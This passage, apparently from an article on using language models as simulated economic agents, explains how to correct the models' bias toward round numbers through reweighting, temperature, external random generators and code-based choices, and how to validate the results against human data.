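Suppose that multiples of 5 make up 50% of people's answers and 90% of the model's. With 25 possible numbers, the weight on a multiple of 5 is 4 for people and 36 for the model, so the correction divides the model's odds of choosing a multiple of 5 over an ordinary number by nine. If the model otherwise behaves like the producer with a spread of 3 whose rival makes 16, it chooses 20 about 48% of the time and its best reply, 22, about 2% of the time. After the correction, these figures are 27% and 8%, the same as under an explicit prior with *w* = 4.

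Changing the model's temperature is a cruder remedy. Temperature controls how variable the answers are by raising the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. If each number is a single token, lowering a weight of 36 to 4 requires a temperature of about 2.6. But this also weakens the model's response to profit, widening the spread from 3 units to 4.8. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting temperature and related settings often improved the overall fit, but these settings cannot change only the number preference. High temperatures can also produce meaningless text, which Coronado-Blázquez found in between 10% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's replies at a temperature of 2.

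Reweighting fails when the model hardly ever gives some answers. If it chooses 17 more than 99.9% of the time, the correction depends on the tiny probabilities of the other numbers, and a sample of a few hundred answers may contain only 17s. For random choices, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* suggests either sampling from the model's probabilities for the valid answers or drawing the number with an external generator. Sampling from the valid answers keeps the model's preference for 17, so only the external generator solves this problem.

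For the producers, the equivalent is to let ordinary code make the final choice. The language model can read the history of the game and predict the rival's output, and the code then applies the divergence rule with an explicit prior. The designer knows exactly what number preference the agent has when it chooses, and can vary *w* to see whether it matters. But the model's prediction may also be round. Predicting 20 instead of 18 lowers the best reply by one unit, so the designer should also check whether the predictions cluster on round numbers.

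Whichever method the designer uses, the last step is to compare the agents' choices with human choices that were not used in the correction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumers, bases the decision to trust, correct or abandon the model on human data from the same task. If the corrected agents still don't reproduce the peaks in people's choices, the designer can abandon the model and either go back to hand-written agents or recruit people. Each new version of the model needs the same measurements, because further training can completely change which numbers it chooses most often.
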